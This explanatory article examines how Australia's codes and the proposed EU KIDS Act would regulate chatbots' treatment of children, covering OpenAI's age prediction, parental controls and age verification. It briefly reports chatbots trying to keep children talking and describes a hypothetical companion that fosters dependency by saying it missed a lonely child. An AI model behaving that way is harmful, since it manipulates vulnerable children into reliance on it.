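Since 9 March 2026, Australia has required AI services to keep children away from certain kinds of harmful material. On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would regulate how chatbots behave towards everyone under 18. It would set no general minimum age, but children under 13 would need a parent's permission to use a chatbot. The proposal isn't law yet, and several member states object to parts of it.

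### How ChatGPT decides who is a child

Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. A company can ask for a birth date, which a child can easily falsify, or estimate age from a face or from behaviour. Checking an identity document is more reliable but reveals more about the person. OpenAI mainly uses the birth date and an estimate from behaviour.

A child can get past ChatGPT's minimum age of 13, and the rule that under-18s need a parent's permission, by typing an earlier year of birth. A company that enforces its minimum age weakly can face action under the DSA. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of under-13s using Instagram and Facebook. OpenAI will soon have the same duty to assess and reduce such risks.

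OpenAI introduced age prediction, its system for estimating users' ages, in January 2026. It said then that the system used the age the user gave, how long the account had existed, the times of day when it was active, and patterns of use over time. The system is supposed to treat users as under 18 unless it can estimate with confidence that they are adults. OpenAI said the EU would get age prediction some weeks after other regions. Its advertising rules, which reached Europe in August, mention an estimated age, suggesting that the EU now has the system.

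At first, the under-18 setting limited graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges, and content that promotes extreme dieting. Since August, OpenAI has provided ChatGPT for Teens to users it identifies as minors.

The age estimate can mistake children for adults and adults for children. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the estimate is right 90% of the time for both children and adults. It would identify 90 of the children and miss ten. It would also mistake 90 of the 900 adults for children, so half of the people in the under-18 version would be adults. Whatever the real figures are, OpenAI can identify more of the children only by misclassifying more adults, unless it improves the software.

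An adult mistakenly placed in the under-18 version can leave it by taking a selfie, which an outside company, Persona, checks. A 15-year-old whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult has little reason to report it. Complaints will therefore come mostly from adults treated as children and give OpenAI almost no information about children treated as adults, which is the more serious problem.

Some children avoid the age estimate by using ChatGPT without an account. When someone isn't signed in, OpenAI has no birth date and little past use from which to judge their age.

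### What parents can control

Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's have been able to set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT and turn off features such as voice, image generation and memory. If OpenAI's software detects signs that the teenager may be in danger, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent.

These controls work only if the teenager cooperates. The teenager has to agree to link accounts and can unlink them later, though the parent is notified. The teenager can also avoid the controls by using a second account or no account, and the parent gets no notice of this. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests showed that the alerts are also unreliable.

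Parental controls also depend on parents knowing that their children use AI tools. Galissaire reports on a YouGov poll in France in which 40% of children aged 11 and 12 said they used general-purpose AI tools at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. That age group probably included fewer than 300 of the 970 children polled, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a 14-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

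Only 32% of the French parents felt they had enough support in helping their children with AI, and 42% said they had none. Among those whose children used AI, 44% weren't comfortable with that use. Better-designed settings won't help much if parents don't know what they are trying to prevent.

In UNICEF's survey, children whose parents restricted what they did online were less likely to have used AI, and UNICEF worries that they will miss out on digital skills. That concern is reasonable for a 16-year-old who will soon need those skills at work, but less persuasive for a nine-year-old, who has years to catch up. The finding is also only a correlation, and parents who restrict internet use may differ from other parents in many ways.

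### Australia's codes

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes apply to many kinds of online service and have covered AI services since 9 March 2026. Industry associations drafted the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner registered and enforces them. They deal with material Australia considers unsuitable for children, including pornography, high-impact violence, and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

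A company whose chatbot could produce such material has to assess how likely that is. If the risk is high, it must check users' ages before giving them access, and asking them to state that they are 18 isn't enough. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaches.

The early evidence that the codes had an effect is that two companion services changed what they offered in Australia. Character.AI removed chat for under-18s there, and Chub AI left the country. The codes don't fully explain these changes, because Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chat for minors. Few Australian children used either service.

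It would be more useful to know whether children now encounter harmful material less often on the assistants that most of them use. eSafety could repeat its survey, which predates the codes, with the same questions and compare the results, though the chatbots will also have changed in the meantime.

The codes cover restricted material that a chatbot produces, such as a sexual image or instructions for self-harm. The controlling behaviour that children most often reported to eSafety, such as a chatbot trying to keep them talking, contains no restricted material, so a company could probably allow it without breaching the codes.

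### The expert panel's report

The EU's plans deal more closely with how chatbots treat children. They began with a panel of experts that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised in 2025. Its co-chairs, Maria Melchior and Jörg Fegert, presented a 156-page report on 13 July 2026. They recommended restricting social media for under-13s throughout the EU (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*).

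5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the ‘Child safety online’ report* (2026) describes a report that goes beyond an age limit. The report also covers video games, video-sharing and AI systems, and calls for companies to prove that their services are safe and suitable for minors. At present, a regulator generally has to show that a company has fallen short. The report also recommends investing in peer counselling and civil society organisations, which could help children who now turn to a chatbot because they can't find anyone else to talk to.

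### What the KIDS Act would require of chatbots

The Commission presented its proposal two months later. Most headlines were about social media, for which it would set age limits, but Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" if minors can access them. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), the same rules would apply to both, so it would make little difference how ChatGPT was classified.

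From the accounts that Roeingh and Galissaire give of Article 14, a company would have to:

- avoid features and behaviour that simulate a personal relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- refrain by default from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it
- give children under 13 access only through tools that let a parent enable and control it
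- assess the risks before releasing the chatbot and keep monitoring them afterwards, though micro and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring
- avoid switching on a chatbot automatically or displaying it prominently inside a social network, video-sharing service or game, avoid encouraging minors to use it, and make it easy to opt out.

The last of these would affect Snapchat's My AI more than ChatGPT. It could matter a lot to younger children, because 23% of the French 11- and 12-year-olds said they regularly used AI built into social media.

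The table compares the proposal's rules for chatbots with those for social media. The details on social media come from Galissaire and from Smalley's *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (2026).

| Age | Social media and video-sharing | Chatbots and companions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account of their own, but a parent can give access to some child-friendly video services | Only with access that a parent enables and controls |
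| 13–14 | A "mini account" that a parent sets up, with limited contacts and an hour a day | No equivalent age limit, but Article 14's design duties apply |
| 15–17 | Their own account, with safer design | The same design duties |

The proposal that the Commission adopted does not ban chatbots for children under 15. Two days before the Commission presented it, a headline in TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* reported a planned ban for that age group, but the article was about a draft and warned that the text could still change.

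The biggest change for ChatGPT would be that the KIDS Act would cover chats without a web search, because it applies to chatbots as such. The DSA designation may not cover those chats.

Published accounts disagree about which companies the proposal covers. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* describes the requirements as applying to very large online platforms, including those that offer chatbots. Taken literally, that would exclude ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine. But the proposal exempts micro and small companies from monitoring, which would be pointless if it covered only the very largest companies. Roeingh and Galissaire, who describe Article 14 in more detail, mention no such limit, and their account is probably better.

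This also makes it unclear which enforcement measures would apply to ChatGPT. LaCasse reports fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue, investigations that end within 90 days, and independent audits of new products, but describes all of them as applying to very large platforms. According to Galissaire, the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act would supervise chatbots, while the DSA's regulators would supervise social media.

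### Who would have to prove their age

The duties in the KIDS Act would apply by default, and a company could treat a user as an adult only after age assurance had established that they were over 18. OpenAI already claims to choose the under-18 version when it is unsure of a user's age, but the proposal would make this a legal obligation and give regulators a reason to ask how OpenAI handles uncertain cases.

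Although the law is about children, its burden would fall largely on adults. A 40-year-old who refused any age check would get a chatbot that by default remembered nothing from previous conversations. Many adults would presumably rather prove their age, so millions would end up taking a check.

How intrusive age checks would be depends on the method. One chapter of the proposal sets out when a company must verify age and when a less certain method, such as an estimate, is enough. OpenAI might be able to keep much of its present system if an estimate is enough for chatbots; otherwise, users would have to verify their age.

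One option is the Commission's own age verification app. LaCasse reports that the Commission expects to release it by the end of 2026 and that companies could use it to meet the requirement. The app is meant to confirm that someone is above a certain age without passing on their name or birth date. That would be much better for privacy than sending a passport scan to every chatbot company.

However, an app of this kind can't verify who is holding the phone. A boy who borrows his adult brother's unlocked phone will still look like an adult. Parental permission is even harder to verify, because the company needs to know that a particular adult is responsible for a particular child, and an ordinary proof of age doesn't show that.

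### When attachment becomes dependency

Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. The act's text seems narrower. Roeingh reads Article 14 as targeting designs likely to make a child dependent, while leaving companionship itself legal.

It would be hard to say where one becomes the other. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, promises to always be there, and invites them to come back when they feel misunderstood. No single message is obviously harmful, but over several months the child may come to rely on the chatbot and see less of other people. The same design might also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

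Existing research would give a company only limited help in testing for this. The company could compare different wordings, as Kim and colleagues did, to see which ones make young people feel closer to a chatbot, but feeling close to a chatbot is not the same as depending on it. To measure dependency, a company would have to follow children for months, but Article 14 requires an assessment before release. Companies would probably make their chatbots avoid a list of suspicious behaviours, such as claiming to miss the child or to be jealous of their friends. That standard would be cruder than the legal test but easier to check.

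Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly mention how companies train their models, although training is one source of the agreeable, human-like replies that encourage attachment. I doubt this is a large gap. The duty covers a system's behaviour, so a company whose training produced a chatbot that encourages attachment would still have to fix it.

The rule on memory is more concrete and could visibly change ChatGPT. Where memory is now on by default for teenagers, the proposal would have it off by default. A chatbot that doesn't remember earlier conversations is less likely to feel like a friend, and OpenAI would store fewer private details that ChatGPT could bring up at the wrong moment.

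But forgetting can be dangerous too. Roeingh notes that if a child mentioned suicidal thoughts last night, a chatbot with no memory of them may misread what the child says today. The safety exception is meant for such cases. The only parent alerts that the Youth AI Safety Institute received came after weeks of worrying conversations, which suggests that OpenAI's alerts may also depend on a longer record. But a company can't always know in advance which remarks will matter, and if it keeps everything in case a child is in danger, the exception could undo much of the rule.

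### The case for an age limit

Supporters of an age limit can argue that it avoids the problem of defining dependency. If 12-year-olds aren't allowed to use companion chatbots, a regulator doesn't have to determine when a 12-year-old's attachment to one has become unhealthy. The research may also take so long to settle that a child who is 11 now will be an adult by then. One rule for everyone would be easier for parents, who wouldn't have to defend their own ban against the claim that everybody else is allowed.

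In 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing services and AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent consents (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). This limit is stricter than the one the Commission has since proposed. Galissaire asks why the Commission would stop under-13s from having accounts on some platforms but let them use companions under a parent's supervision.

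The French poll gives some support to the case for stricter limits on AI companions. In the poll, 16% of children aged 11 and 12 said they regularly used them. Among young people who used companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of general-purpose AI users. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of everyone surveyed, though this may be because unhappy teenagers are more likely to seek a companion.

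However, an age limit only for companion chatbots would miss most of what worries parents. In Australia, far more children confide in assistants than in companions, and 14% of the French 11- and 12-year-olds who used AI tools of any kind said they confided in them. A limit that included ChatGPT would cover those conversations, but children under the limit would also lose its help with homework, and researchers haven't shown that chatbots harm children in general.

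Children might also ignore an age limit. LaCasse writes that Australian teenagers have found fairly easy ways round the ban on social media accounts, as eSafety identified in August. A limit can still reduce use without ending it. But a child who gets in by posing as an adult loses the protections meant for children, so a limit with weak checks could leave the most determined children worse off.

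### The case for safer design

On 8 September, nine days before the Commission presented its proposal, more than 140 organisations and experts wrote to von der Leyen. The signatories included Amnesty International, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CyberSafeKids. They wanted any age limits to be proportionate and to come with binding standards for how companies design services that minors can use.

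According to 5Rights Foundation, which published the letter, the signatories asked the EU to define what makes a service safe for each age group up to 18, and to ban or restrict features known to be risky for minors. A company would have to show that it complied before launching or updating a service, and independent auditors would check it afterwards. A board of independent experts, with children and young people among its members, would help keep the standards up to date. Authorities could punish breaches by restricting access to the EU market, and companies could be directly liable for harm to children.

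Their best argument is that safe design protects children even if their parents have never heard of parental controls or don't use them. In the letter, they say that parental controls and consent should not replace safe design, and they ask the EU not to shift the burden of safety onto parents or children. Safe design also helps after a child turns 13 or 15, when most age limits end or become looser.

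Requiring approval before every update would be difficult for chatbots, though. Companies change their models often, and a small change in training can alter thousands of replies. Reviewing each version might delay all updates, including safety improvements. If regulators approved only major versions, a company could make a chatbot more flattering between approvals. A sensible rule would need to define which changes require approval.

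The Commission adopted part of this approach. Article 14 would create binding design duties and require a risk assessment before release, going beyond the DSA guidelines, which cover only platforms. In *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomes covering companions and general chatbots in one framework, because existing EU law doesn't deal adequately with emotional dependency or with harmful replies to a child in crisis. It still wants changes to make the protections clearer, independently verified and enforceable.

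### Privacy, access and cost

The main privacy objection to age checks is that companies must learn something about adults as well as children to tell them apart. Agustín Reyna, who directs the European Consumer Organisation, agrees that children need better protection online but told The New York Times that age verification was "not a silver bullet" and would raise serious privacy concerns.

Daniel Friedlaender, senior vice-president of CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies, also warned in comments to Reuters that a large store of ages, identity credentials and links between children and their parents would attract criminals. The Commission's app could reduce the risks from storing ages and credentials if it works as intended. The links between parents and children are harder to avoid because the proposal gives parents such a large role. Even so, ChatGPT already holds information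 far more sensitive than a birth date.

Others worry about what children would lose if access were restricted. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from an American technology policy think tank, opposes bans and sweeping age or content restrictions. It argues that families approach technology differently and children have different needs, so governments should start with parental controls that are easy to find and understand. It gives qualified support to the CHATBOT Act, a bill two US senators introduced in April 2026, because the bill would let parents adjust what a chatbot does for their child.

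This argument works best for children with attentive parents. A 12-year-old who uses ChatGPT to practise French loses something under a ban, and her parents are well placed to make an exception. The argument works badly for a 12-year-old who is afraid of his father and wants to ask somebody whether that is normal. If a parent has to enable access, he can't ask a chatbot without involving the person he is afraid of. The KIDS Act would affect him as badly as ITIF's approach, or worse, since parental controls are currently optional. Legislators could reduce the loss by making it easy for such children to find a helpline that needs no parental permission.

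The technology companies also object that the rules overlap. Friedlaender told Reuters that the KIDS Act would create duplication that weakened protection for children and consumers. Companies have an interest in fewer rules, but ChatGPT does illustrate the overlap. The Commission would supervise its search function under the DSA, AI Act authorities would supervise its conversations under the KIDS Act, and data protection authorities would still be responsible for how it handles a child's messages, so a single chat could involve all three. Galissaire notes that the proposal includes a call for the authorities to coordinate, and thinks coordination will become more important. Overlap alone doesn't show that children would be less safe, though it could give each authority a reason to wait for another to act.

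### Where the proposal stands

The Commission invited children, parents, teachers and companies to comment on the KIDS Act by 26 November 2026. It will summarise the comments for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before the proposal can become law, and either can ask for changes.

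A common age for social media accounts is one of the European Commission's main aims. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents 15 as a replacement for national rules that have begun to diverge. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act*, reported on 24 November that Estonia rejects age limits, several countries criticise the mini accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, and Germany is among those with doubts about making parents prove custody. Luxembourg had called for a coherent set of rules a few days earlier, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Calls For Coherent Regulatory Framework as Part of EU Kids Act* (2026).

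Most of these objections are about social media, but the one about custody could also apply to chatbots. If a company must let a parent control an under-13's access, it needs a way to confirm that the adult is the child's parent. A strict check would mean collecting family documents and could be especially awkward for separated parents or foster carers. Without a strict check, a 12-year-old could ask an older cousin to pose as the parent.

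The Parliament may push for tighter rules on AI companions, given its earlier call for a minimum age of 16. OpenAI's duties under the DSA start in January 2027 regardless of what the two institutions decide, so its first assessment of the risks to minors will be due while they are still negotiating.
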